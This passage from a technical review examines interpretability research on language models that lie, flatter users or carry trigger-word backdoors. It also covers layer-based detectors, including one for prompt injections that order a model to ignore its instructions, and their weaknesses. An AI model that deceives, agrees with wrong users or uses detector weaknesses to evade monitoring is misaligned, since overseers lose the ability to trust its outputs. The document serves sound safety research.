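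In 282 of the 500 cases (56%), the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. It lost its lead in the later part of the network in 154 cases and only at the last step in 128. Ma and colleagues attribute this to feed-forward blocks overwriting information that attention has brought in from the document with memorised facts. Because they selected cases where the document and the memorised facts conflict, the 56% does not estimate how often the correct answer ranks first at an earlier layer when a model makes an ordinary error.

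An answer can also briefly rank first by chance. Suppose four candidates are equally plausible and the leader is picked at random at each of three stages before the output. The correct answer would then lead at least once in 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of cases. This hypothetical example shows why the count needs a baseline, such as how often an equally plausible wrong answer takes the lead and loses it, but Ma and colleagues give none. The 128 late losses look less like random movement, though they could still partly reflect the last layers' general switch to preparing the next word, which the Jacobian lens also shows.

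An answer that ranks first and is later replaced can also be a normal step in reasoning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. In Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic, for example, intermediate results ranked first before later results correctly replaced them. A model might similarly start from a default answer and revise it using the rest of the prompt. Such revisions would often improve the answer, but a sample containing only errors excludes those improvements.

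Ma and colleagues also tried to reverse the loss. Their method compares the model's scores with and without the context to pick a token that the context supports. It then looks for feed-forward blocks whose output u lowers that token's score, meaning that u·w is negative, where w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. To each of these outputs it adds

−α (u·w / |w|²) w.

With α = 1, this exactly cancels the block's direct push against the token. On NQ-Swap, a dataset where documents directly contradict what the model has memorized, accuracy rose by 10 to 27 percentage points in four models. But an older method that only adjusts the final scores, by contrasting them with the model's scores without the document, raised accuracy by 9 to 25 points. Much of the information needed to recover the document's answer was therefore still present at the output, even when the model's first choice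 was wrong.

In the experiments with false examples, the late layers followed the prompt over what the model had learned, but here they do the opposite. So when a middle layer and a late one favour different answers, the direction of the change alone does not show which is true.

### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 letter-counting questions, such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The questions were not misleading and gave the models no reason to deceive. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three numbers.

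Linear probes on the word's last token nevertheless read the right count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words that were not in the training data. At the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. Some of the information apparently never reaches that token, which is a different failure from suppression.

To look for suppression, Datta and colleagues took questions the models had answered wrongly. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward block widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the final attention block by 9 and the final feed-forward block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening came from the final feed-forward block, which added about 7.5 points.

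This measure can grow without any change in the model's preference. If "1" has a probability of 0.02 and "2" has 0.01 at one layer, the gap is 0.01. If they have 0.60 and 0.30 at the output, the gap is 0.30, but "1" is twice as likely as "2" at both points. Both numbers have gained probability from unrelated words. The gap also has to be positive at the output because the sample contains only wrong answers. Patching experiments, which compared the numbers' scores directly, give stronger evidence. The researchers copied the output of one late attention head from a run where the model favoured the right count into a run with a changed word or letter. The model then favoured that count less, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the runs. This suggests that some suppression is real, but the result concerns one head in one model.

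### A misplaced cut-off

A simpler explanation for Qwen's tendency to answer 1 is that the model may always raise the score for "1" so much that the evidence about the word can't overcome it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied such a case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a probe at layer 18 of 28 (64% depth) reached an AUROC of 0.964.

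Later layers seem to have kept some of the information about validity that the model had worked out earlier, even though it answered "YES" for every conclusion. Villuri and colleagues also examined the margin, which is the final score of "YES" minus that of "NO". It was always positive but usually larger for valid conclusions, and it distinguished valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 1. The valid conclusions rank above the invalid ones, but a cut-off at zero gives "YES" for all four. Moving the cut-off to 3 makes every answer correct. For Qwen3-0.6B, moving the cut-off to its best value, about 2.93, raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on kinds of argument that weren't used to choose it. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It centred the margins on zero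 and mostly kept their order.

The probe still did better than the margin, by 0.076 AUROC in the smallest model, 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. The last two differences are barely distinguishable from zero, but on the 82 questions that the 4-billion model answered wrongly, a probe was right 63% of the time. Not all of the probes' success came from logic. On the smallest model, a probe given only the conclusion reached 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sound implausible by themselves.

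Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to test models whose answers are uninformative. If the margin ranks the answers well, the cut-off is wrong. If the probe succeeds and the margin is near 0.5, the model contains the information but does not use it in its output. If both are near 0.5, there is no sign that the model computed the answer. On a task that required following a long path through a grid, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54, which suggests that the model had mostly failed to compute the position.

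### How large the gap is

The size of the gap between probes and answers evidently depends on the task, and on whether the comparison uses the model's final scores or only its written answer. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) cites work by Park, Pyun and Jo that found almost no gap on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Villuri and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues that measured a relative gap of 40% on factual questions.

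Rana's own experiments suggest that many wrong answers involve a close contest with no late reversal. Four models answered 2,256 questions whose answers recur, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the activations from all questions to which the model had given that answer. The answer a model was going to give became much easier to identify at a single layer, between 47% and 71% depth. Some wrong answers were near misses, where the model picked the right option when it saw the same question as multiple choice. For near misses, the right answer was typically already first or second at that layer. It was still detectable at the end, where its rank in the final output distinguished near misses from real gaps in knowledge about as well as its rank at the earlier layer did (AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82, against 0.75 to 0.82 at the earlier layer).

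Liu and colleagues had already separated several causes of disagreement between a probe and the model's output. One, which they call confabulation, occurs when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer while the probe's prediction is uncertain. Another, heterogeneity, occurs when the probe and the model are more accurate on different questions. Where heterogeneity occurs, averaging their predictions with suitable weights improves accuracy. In GPT-J, this raised accuracy on science questions from 88.6% for the probe alone to 90.5%.

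CREAK, a set of true and false claims, was the only dataset where confident contradictions resembling deception were common. The models' direct answers on CREAK were right 50% to 51% of the time, about what they would score on a balanced set by always giving the same answer. A misplaced cut-off could therefore have produced many of the cases that looked most like deception. Liu and colleagues thought better prompts would probably change the CREAK results.

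### Experiments that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer led by chance | Equally plausible wrong answers lead and lose just as often | No baseline for the 282 cases |
| The early signal did not influence the answer | Strengthening it at that layer does not change the reply | True before the layer where answers become readable in Rana's models, false after it |
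| The output has a misplaced cut-off | Final scores still rank the answers well, and one constant restores accuracy | Explains most of the failure in Qwen3-0.6B |
| The information did not reach the answer's position | Probes work on the word but not at the end of the prompt | Partly true for letter counting |
| Particular components push the answer down | Removing them restores it, and removing random ones does not | Partly true for false examples in GPT-J |

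Rana tested the second explanation on questions the model had answered wrongly, by shifting the activations from the average for the given answer to the average for the right one. At 90% depth, this corrected 83% to 97% of the errors, while random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. Before the layer where answers became readable, the same method corrected at most 1%, although a classifier could already identify the answer the model would give in 20% to 55% of cases. If a right answer appears that early and then disappears, later layers may not have overridden anything the model was using.

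A fixed preference for one label cannot explain the results with false examples, because Halawi and colleagues corrected for it. For tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median for the dataset, and they made a similar correction for tasks with more labels. The late layers must therefore have worsened the ranking itself.

### Instructions to lie

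A misplaced cut-off cannot explain consistent lying either. When a model's scores rank true statements above false ones, moving the cut-off too far makes all its answers the same, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced set. Accuracy can fall far below 50% only if the ranking reverses.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of plain factual statements correctly when told to be truthful and 10% when told to be deceptive, reversing most of its answers. Gemma-2-2B fell from 95% to 49%, but it may have given one answer nearly every time. Mistral-7B stayed at 92%, so it mostly ignored the instruction. Treating all three as examples of lying would mix different behaviours.

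The same study used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features with only a few active at once, to compare activations under the truthful and deceptive instructions. In Llama, the average features under these two instructions differed most between layers 10 and 16 (31% to 50% depth), while truthful and neutral instructions gave similar features at all layers. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction. These features may represent the instruction itself, since only the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

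The researchers infer from the success of their probes that the model keeps the facts and that later layers select the opposite word. The probes do not test this, because they may have detected the answer the model was about to give instead of the truth.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed the change layer by layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed one truth direction from prompts that asked for honest answers and another from prompts that asked for lies, keeping only trials where the model complied. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 (28% depth) they moved apart, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite.

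Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model retrieving a fact and then rotating its representation. But the directions can also move apart while the representation of the fact stays fixed. Suppose, as in the example for the quirky models, that a layer stores the truth with strength a in one coordinate and the coming answer with strength b in another. The honest direction is then proportional to (a, b) and the lying one to (a, −b), so their cosine similarity is

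(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

If a stays at 3 while b grows from 1 to 3 to 5, it falls from 0.8 to 0 to −0.47. The apparent rotation comes entirely from the growing signal for the coming answer.

The causal test is consistent with both accounts. Yang and colleagues copied the average output of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying the outputs of a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, produced most of the change in the answer, and the rotation grew as the answer changed. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, but they do not claim that the rotation causes the lie.

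### Failed and successful lies

Models sometimes give the true answer even when told to lie. Comparing these failed lies with successful ones keeps the instruction the same while the answer differs. Yang and colleagues plotted the path of each response through the layers along three directions. One separates true from false statements, another separates instructions to be honest from instructions to lie, and the third separates successful from failed lies.

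Honest answers, failed lies and successful lies started close together and began to separate at around layer 9. Failed lies stayed with successful lies along the direction for the instruction, but with honest answers along the direction for success. A classifier that used these positions at all layers identified the type of response with 90% accuracy on new statements and 77% on new wordings of the instructions, compared with 33% for guessing. Because it also used the late layers, where the answer is nearly settled, the result does not show that layer 9 is enough to predict whether a lie will succeed.

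Some answers counted as failed lies may actually be lies. If a model wrongly represents a true statement as false and answers "True", it is lying, but its answer is labeled truthful if the labels are based on the facts.

The pattern also appeared when prompts did not mention lying, for instance when the model played a salesperson who earns commission. A classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie was 68% accurate on these cases, compared with 82% for one trained on the cases themselves. The left–right direction reversed in the same way without any lying, when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. Wrong answers caused by a lack of knowledge showed no orderly reversal. The reversal therefore seems to accompany any task where the model transforms an answer it already has.

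### Heads shared by flattery and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the components involved in sycophancy and lying in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed between prompts where a user stated a wrong opinion about a trivia question and prompts where the opinion was correct. For "factual lying", Pandey compared prompts containing a false statement with prompts containing a true one.

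The heads that changed most were largely the same for both. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were shared, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the models, the share ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Seven models were also tested with prompts that told them to assert something false, and the overlap with sycophancy ranged from 25% to 74%.

The name "factual lying" is misleading, because the model only reads the statement and doesn't assert it. Both comparisons also contrast a wrong claim in the prompt with a correct one, so the overlap is evidence of heads that respond to wrong claims, whoever makes them, and not necessarily of a shared mechanism for deceiving. A control supports this reading: when Pandey replaced the lying prompts with a task that did not involve correctness, the number of shared heads in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 to 5.

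Several causal tests followed:

| Test | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Sets the shared heads' output to zero | Agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81% in Gemma-2-2B |
| Projection ablation | Removes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream | Agreement rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B, and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B |
| Activation patching | Copies the shared heads' output from one run into another | Restored the original behaviour in models up to 70 billion parameters, while random heads had almost no effect at that size |
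| Path patching | Changes single connections between heads, or from a head to the output | In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the same connections mattered for sycophancy and both kinds of lying (correlations above 0.97) |

Agreement rose when Pandey silenced the heads, so the heads seem to help the model resist a wrong user. This seems to conflict with Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. Zeroing the heads barely changed Gemma's accuracy on isolated statements (69% before, 70% after), so other parts of the model must be able to judge those statements without them. The same check on Qwen3-8B is uninformative because its accuracy was 50% both before and after.

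In the 70-billion-parameter models, knocking out the shared heads did not have the expected effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, with other heads taking over. The heads can influence the answer at that size, but the tests do not show that they are necessary. Projection ablation does not show this either, because it removes a direction no matter which components wrote it.

Training can reduce sycophancy without removing the shared heads. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time. Its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, did so 3.5% of the time, but 51 of its top 72 heads were still shared, down from 57. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement to about 50% in the older model and 31% in the newer one. The newer model seems to depend more on this direction to resist agreeing with wrong users, but it was still less sycophantic than the older model without it.

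Agreement might have risen because silencing the heads removed the model's ability to tell wrong users from right ones, or only because it shifted the cut-off and made the model more likely to agree with everyone. Testing the altered model on both kinds of user would show which explanation is correct. If its final scores still favoured agreement more strongly when the user was right, the information would have survived, and adjusting the scores by a single constant could restore much of the model's resistance. If the scores no longer differed between the two, the heads would have been carrying the information.

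## Detectors built on change from layer to layer

When a late layer reverses an answer that an earlier layer favoured, the change might serve as a warning even if nobody can check the answer. Several researchers have used this idea to build detectors that read the same case at many layers and look for an unusual pattern across them. An ensemble that only averages its probes' scores would miss such a pattern. These detectors are worth the extra effort only if they catch cases that a good probe or outlier test on one layer would not.

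### How unusual a set of scores is

Mallen and colleagues built a detector for their quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. They trained a probe at every layer on Alice's easy questions. For a new question, each probe gives its log-odds, which is the total w·h + b before the sigmoid. A 32-layer model therefore yields a list x of 32 numbers. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the lists from Alice's easy questions, with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scored each new list by its Mahalanobis distance

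d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The training data includes no questions from Bob. The detector only measures how far a case is from the trusted cases, accounting for how the layers' scores usually vary together.

Two layers are enough to see what this distance reacts to. Suppose each layer's scores have a variance of 1 and the two layers correlate at r. If a new case lies a above the average at one layer and b above it at the other, then

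d² = (a + b)² / (2(1 + r)) + (a − b)² / (2(1 − r)).

The first term depends on the level the layers share and the second on the difference between them. At r = 0.9 the divisors are 3.8 and 0.2, so the squared difference gets 19 times the weight of the squared sum.

| Shift at the two layers | Distance | Share of trusted cases that lie further out |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.03 | 59% |
| (1, −1) | 4.47 | About 1 in 22,000 |
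| (4.36, 4.36) | 4.47 | About 1 in 22,000 |

Correlations this high are plausible on easy questions, where most probes give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. If a late probe's scores match Bob's answer while a middle probe's still match the truth, the case should stand out. But a large distance doesn't always mean that the layers disagree, as the last row shows. Agreement isn't always the normal pattern either. If two layers' scores usually move in opposite directions, with r = −0.9, the first two distances in the table swap.

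Mallen and colleagues tested whether the distance separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Average AUROC over 11 datasets ranged from 0.90 with contrast-consistent search to 0.95 with the best supervised probes. AUROC was close to 1 on most individual datasets and lowest on capitals, science questions and authors (0.69 to 0.90), where the models behaved much the same with either name. Other researchers had found it helpful to remove the diagonal of the covariance matrix, but here that lowered the averages to between 0.88 and 0.91.

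In practice, a user would also need a cut-off. If the user had only easy trusted questions to set it on, Alice's hard questions might also exceed it, because they are unusual too.

### What the outlier test detects

The detector could also succeed by recognising the names, without detecting any conflict between truth and output. In EleutherAI's *mad research update*, it did significantly worse when tested on varied names absent from its training data. This was unexpected, since a good truth probe should not depend on the name.

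EleutherAI then tried outlier tests on whole activation vectors, again in Mistral 7B. Mahalanobis distances computed at each layer and then combined had an average AUROC of 0.87. A method that could also use the unlabelled test cases reached 0.94. The second method would suit someone who collects suspicious cases and reviews them later, but not someone who has to stop the first one.

Johnston and colleagues later compared Mistral with Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors using Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 in Mistral and 0.74 in Llama. In Llama, detectors did very well on arithmetic but averaged below 0.8 on every other dataset, often near chance. Part of the reason is that Llama had learned Bob's errors less thoroughly, but detection was also poor on sentiment, where Llama had clearly learned them. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model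 can develop faulty behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

Johnston and colleagues also split the test questions by whether Bob's rule happened to give the right answer. Where it did, the truth and the expected output were the same, so a detector that looks for conflict between them should have found little. Yet the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on those questions than on the others, with AUROCs of 0.83 against 0.79 in Mistral and 0.75 against 0.71 in Llama. It seems to detect that the model is following Bob's rule, whether or not the answer is wrong. That is a reasonable goal for an anomaly detector, but it is different from detecting a lie. These detectors used activations instead of probe scores, so the original detector may behave differently.

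### The path of a prediction

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to look for prompt injections, in which text from an attacker tells the model to disregard its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without a message telling it to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log probability the lens gave each possible answer. They combined these numbers into one list per question, which they call the prediction trajectory.

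Belrose and colleagues then trained two standard outlier methods on normal lists. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a case as unusual if a few splits are enough to isolate it. The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data is around a case with how densely packed it is around the case's neighbours. For comparison, the team also ran a version of the Mahalanobis distance on the whole activation vector at the middle layer. The table gives AUROC, and for the lens it shows the better of the two outlier methods.

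| Dataset | Accuracy before and during the attack | Tuned-lens path | Middle layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
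| MC-TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The path worked best where the attack nearly always succeeded. This makes sense, because an injection that the model ignores should leave its predictions almost unchanged. MC-TACO does not fit this explanation, since the attack did great damage there but the path still missed many cases.

The middle layer did as well as the path on six datasets, better on two, and clearly worse only on ARC-Challenge. But the comparison is uneven because the middle layer supplied thousands of numbers and the lens only a few per layer. The middle-layer vector may also have revealed the attacker's message regardless of its effect on the answer. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They did not run the outlier methods on the lens's readout from a single layer, so it is unclear whether the path mattered or one unusual set of answer probabilities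 was enough.

### Agreement between layers as confidence

A model often answers more accurately if it writes out its reasoning first. Researchers can improve the result further by sampling many chains of reasoning and taking a majority vote. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, gave more weight to chains whose answer had support from many layers. They applied the logit lens at the answer token and computed

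internal consistency = (earlier layers that predict the final answer) / (L − 1),

where L is the number of layers. Suppose three chains end in "True" with a consistency of 0.55 each, and two end in "False" with 0.9 each. A plain vote gives "True", but the weighted totals are 1.65 and 1.80, so "False" wins.

On one set of logic puzzles, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question was. Without a correction, a disagreement with that layer would only have reflected this bias. Xie and colleagues therefore balanced "True" and "False" separately at each layer, which requires a set of cases with a roughly known mix of answers.

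In one puzzle about made-up creatures, Mistral-7B had to work out whether Polly the jompus was amenable. The chain with the highest consistency (0.875) followed the stated rules to the right answer, while the one with the lowest (0.656) relied on a rule that wasn't in the puzzle. Chains that led to wrong answers also had lower consistency on average.

Low agreement between layers may only mean that the model is unsure. Suppose two layers measure the same quantity with independent noise, and each is judged against the same cut-off. The layers disagree 4% of the time if the true value is two standard deviations of the noise above the cut-off, and half the time if it is exactly at the cut-off. Neither layer contains anything the other lacks, and a score near the cut-off at one layer would already have shown the uncertainty.

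For comparison, Xie and colleagues weighted each chain by the gap between the final layer's probabilities for its top two answers. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets with 40 chains per question. The first number in each cell is for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the second is for a prompt that splits the problem into simpler sub-problems.

| Model | Equal votes | Weighted by final-layer confidence | Weighted by agreement | Agreement with learned layer weights |
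|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.8 / 69.8 | 62.2 / 70.3 | 62.4 / 71.0 | 63.8 / 73.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.9 / 79.1 | 69.9 / 79.6 | 70.6 / 79.4 | 71.2 / 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 78.4 | 74.9 / 79.2 | 76.1 / 79.1 | 76.8 / 81.2 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 79.6 / 83.1 | 80.1 / 83.6 | 80.6 / 83.2 | 81.1 / 84.4 |

Across the eight comparisons, agreement beat equal votes by an average of 0.9 percentage points but final-layer confidence by only 0.3, so most of its benefit is available from the last layer. It beat final-layer confidence in all four models with ordinary reasoning, but in only one of the four with sub-problems.

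Xie and colleagues got a larger improvement by fitting one weight per layer on 500 labelled examples from each dataset. Weights fitted on the logic puzzles worked almost as well on the other datasets. Equal weighting counts noisy early layers as much as informative ones, so much of this gain may come from ignoring bad layers. Comparing the learned weights with the single most useful layer would have tested this.

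Agreement between layers is also not comparable across prompts. When models wrote out their reasoning, their answers were more accurate but agreement between layers was lower. A detector with a threshold set on direct answers could therefore flag many good answers that follow written reasoning.

### Classifiers that read each layer's update

The methods described so far reduce each layer to one or a few numbers. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) kept the whole vector but replaced each layer's activation with its displacement, the vector that layer added to the residual stream. They argue that subtracting the previous state removes much of the persistent information about particular words, so a classifier has to rely more on how the model processes them.

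They first tried simple measures of movement, including the length of each displacement (velocity) and the angle between successive ones (curvature). Velocity worked best, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy at choosing answers. They then trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time, on the displacements at every token and layer. In a 32-layer model, a question and answer totaling 20 tokens produce a sequence of 640 vectors. The LSTM outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

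Damirchi and colleagues trained the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset of questions at a time and tested it on eight others. Its average accuracy on those others was higher than that of a linear probe on the middle layer for all eight training sets they report, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. They also removed parts of the input to find out where the gain came from. The table gives average accuracy on datasets not used in training.

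| Classifier and input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, middle layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| LSTM, all layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| Displacements from all layers and tokens, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM, all layers and tokens, ordinary activations | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
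| LSTM, all layers and tokens, displacements | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |

The second and last rows use the same kind of classifier, so the difference between them is good evidence that reading many layers helped. That difference was 8.9 points after training on ARC-Challenge and 5.6 after ARC-Easy. Given only the middle layer, the LSTM did no better than a linear probe. It might have done better with a different single layer, but the middle one is the only single layer the table includes for the LSTM.

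There is less evidence that the change between layers is what matters. Ordinary activations transferred better than displacements after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well after ARC-Easy, and worse after OpenBookQA. The two inputs contain nearly the same information, because adding up the displacements to any layer gives that layer's activation minus the starting embedding. Results were also mixed in a related test on toxic language, where displacements transferred slightly better than activations in three models and slightly worse in the fourth.

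The classifier was less accurate without the order of the displacements, which Damirchi and colleagues take as evidence that the sequence of updates carries information. But it also lacked information about which token and layer each displacement came from. A classifier given each layer's number but not the order of the tokens would separate these effects.

The LSTM's average after training on ARC-Challenge is hard to interpret because of its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It reached 96.9% there, while an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself reached 85.1%. Transfer rarely beats training on the target data by so much, so something other than a general sign of truth may have raised the score. Without BoolQ, the LSTM's average advantage over the linear probe falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

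Answer length is another possible shortcut for the classifier. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which studies paths across tokens at a fixed layer, stresses that geometric measures can change just because a text is longer. The LSTM's sequence also grows with every token. If right answers in a dataset tend to be longer than wrong ones, the classifier could learn to tell them apart by counting steps. A control with answers of equal length would rule this out.

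Damirchi and colleagues tested answers taken from multiple-choice datasets, not text the model wrote itself, so their results concern correctness and not lying.

### Changing top words in trained liars

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested a much simpler measure directly on trained lies. It applies the logit lens at each of the upper layers and counts how many different words rank first. The count is 1 if the top word is "Paris" at all of these layers, and 3 if it moves from "Paris" to "Rome" to "London". Nyoma hypothesized that a model is less stable from layer to layer when it lies about something it knows.

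The main test used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Nyoma trained one copy to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. The count separated the triggered lies from the same copy's honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92.

Wrong answers might cause instability even if the model has not learned the right ones. To control for this, Nyoma trained a second copy, the "naive liar", only on the wrong answers. The count separated the first copy's lies from the naive liar's identical answers with an AUROC of 0.97, so wrong answers alone do not explain the result.

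The control leaves two other explanations open. Only the lying condition had the trigger word in the prompt, so the extra word itself could have made the predictions less stable. Training a copy to keep answering correctly after the trigger would test this. The lying copy had also learned two conflicting ways to answer, while the naive liar had learned one. Switching between two behaviours might cause instability even if neither involved hiding the truth.

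Another of Nyoma's results counts against the idea that a true answer and a false one simply compete across the layers. The logit lens recovered the correct answer from intermediate layers in only 5% to 15% of cases, so the words that changed from layer to layer were mostly not a suppressed correct answer, at least as far as this method can detect.

The sample was tiny, with 25 facts for training and 20 for testing. With 20 lies and 20 honest answers, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.05. Nyoma reports the count for only this one small model.

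Tests on larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, used a companion measure called residual rank. It takes the activation vectors of all tokens at one layer and asks how much of their variation lies outside the eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the directions, in descending order. Nyoma averages the result over layers, so it doesn't compare layers. In GPT-2 small and medium, the measure was more than twice as high for triggered lies as for the naive liar's answers.

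Residual rank also rises with the length of the text. A text of eight tokens or fewer always scores 0, because its vectors span at most eight directions. With 16 equally strong directions the score is 0.5, and with 32 it is 0.75. Most of the lies in the larger models came from role-play instructions, which made their prompts longer than the honest ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length with neutral filler, and every lie still scored higher than the honest answer to the same question. But the padding did not control for the variety of the tokens. The filler repeated the word "Note:", and repeated words probably add fewer new directions than a varied instruction of the same length.

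The measure also responds to uncertainty. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it averaged 0.208 for genuine wrong guesses and 0.176 for honest answers. Lies and guesses were easier to tell apart in Qwen2.5-7B, and their scores did not overlap in Phi-3-mini.

### Comparison with a single good layer

None of these experiments shows that disagreement between layers adds information that one good layer lacks. Damirchi and colleagues come closest, since they gave the same classifier one layer and then all of them. But a classifier given every layer can improve without using disagreement, either by relying on whichever layer suits a particular dataset or by averaging out errors that differ between layers.

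Mallen et al. report no single-layer version of their detector. The closest substitute is a set of later tests on quirky models, in which EleutherAI and Johnston et al. compared outlier scores from single layers with scores combined across layers. For Mahalanobis distance in EleutherAI's Mistral models, the combination did better on average than any one layer. On questions about city populations, single layers averaged an AUROC of 0.64 and the combination reached 1.00. In Llama, however, layer 10 (31% depth) did best on average. It scored 1.00 on modular addition, compared with 0.96 for the combination, and 0.98 on multiplication, compared with 1.00.

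Disagreement between layers can't explain the cases where combining them helped, because each layer contributed only its unsigned distance from its own average. In the two-layer example, shifts of (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same pair of distances, so a detector that combines those distances can't tell the two cases apart. The original detector could, because it kept the signed scores together.

Detectors built on change between layers also need to be compared with a strong single-layer probe. The best single-layer probes of Boxo and colleagues were more than 90% accurate, which leaves little room for improvement. They also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained another, which gave about 20 directions related to deception in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion one. A single layer can thus support many different probes, and disagreement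 among them might be as informative as disagreement between probes at different depths. Nyoma's own single-layer probe, at 70% depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, separated role-play lies from honest answers perfectly, but all the lies shared one prompt template, which the probe may have detected.

The formula for two layers suggests a direct test. A researcher would calibrate the probes to a common scale, then split their scores for each case into the average and each layer's departure from it. The next step would be to compare four detectors on kinds of lie absent from their training data: the best single layer, the average alone, the departures alone, and the average and departures together. Disagreement between layers would improve detection only if the combined detector beat both the best single layer and the average alone. The comparison should include honest answers about which the model is as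 uncertain as it is about the lies, because layers also disagree on cases near the cut-off.

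## Telling lies from role-play, honest error and sincere false belief

Suppose a detector compares a probe at a middle layer with one at a late layer and flags the model's answer when they disagree about it. A lie could trigger the detector, but so could several kinds of honest answer. The table shows the expected pattern in each case, assuming that both probes were trained on ordinary honest answers and that the late probe tracks what the model is about to output, as late probes sometimes did in the quirky models. A probe "accepts" an answer if it classifies the answer as true.

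| Case | Example | Middle layer | Late layer | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model represents Canberra as Australia's capital and says "Sydney" to mislead | Rejects | Accepts | Yes |
| Openly played role | It says "Sydney" while playing a character who is bad at geography | Rejects, or accepts if the role changes what the model represents | Accepts | Sometimes |
| Report of what a human would believe | It gives "Sydney" as the answer most tourists would choose | Rejects | Accepts | Yes |
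| Hard question still being worked out | It starts from "Sydney", corrects itself and says "Canberra" | Rejects | Accepts | Yes |
| No view | It guesses where an obscure person was born | Near the cut-off | Near the cut-off, or accepts | By chance |
| Sincere false belief | It has wrongly learned that the capital is Sydney | Accepts | Accepts | No |

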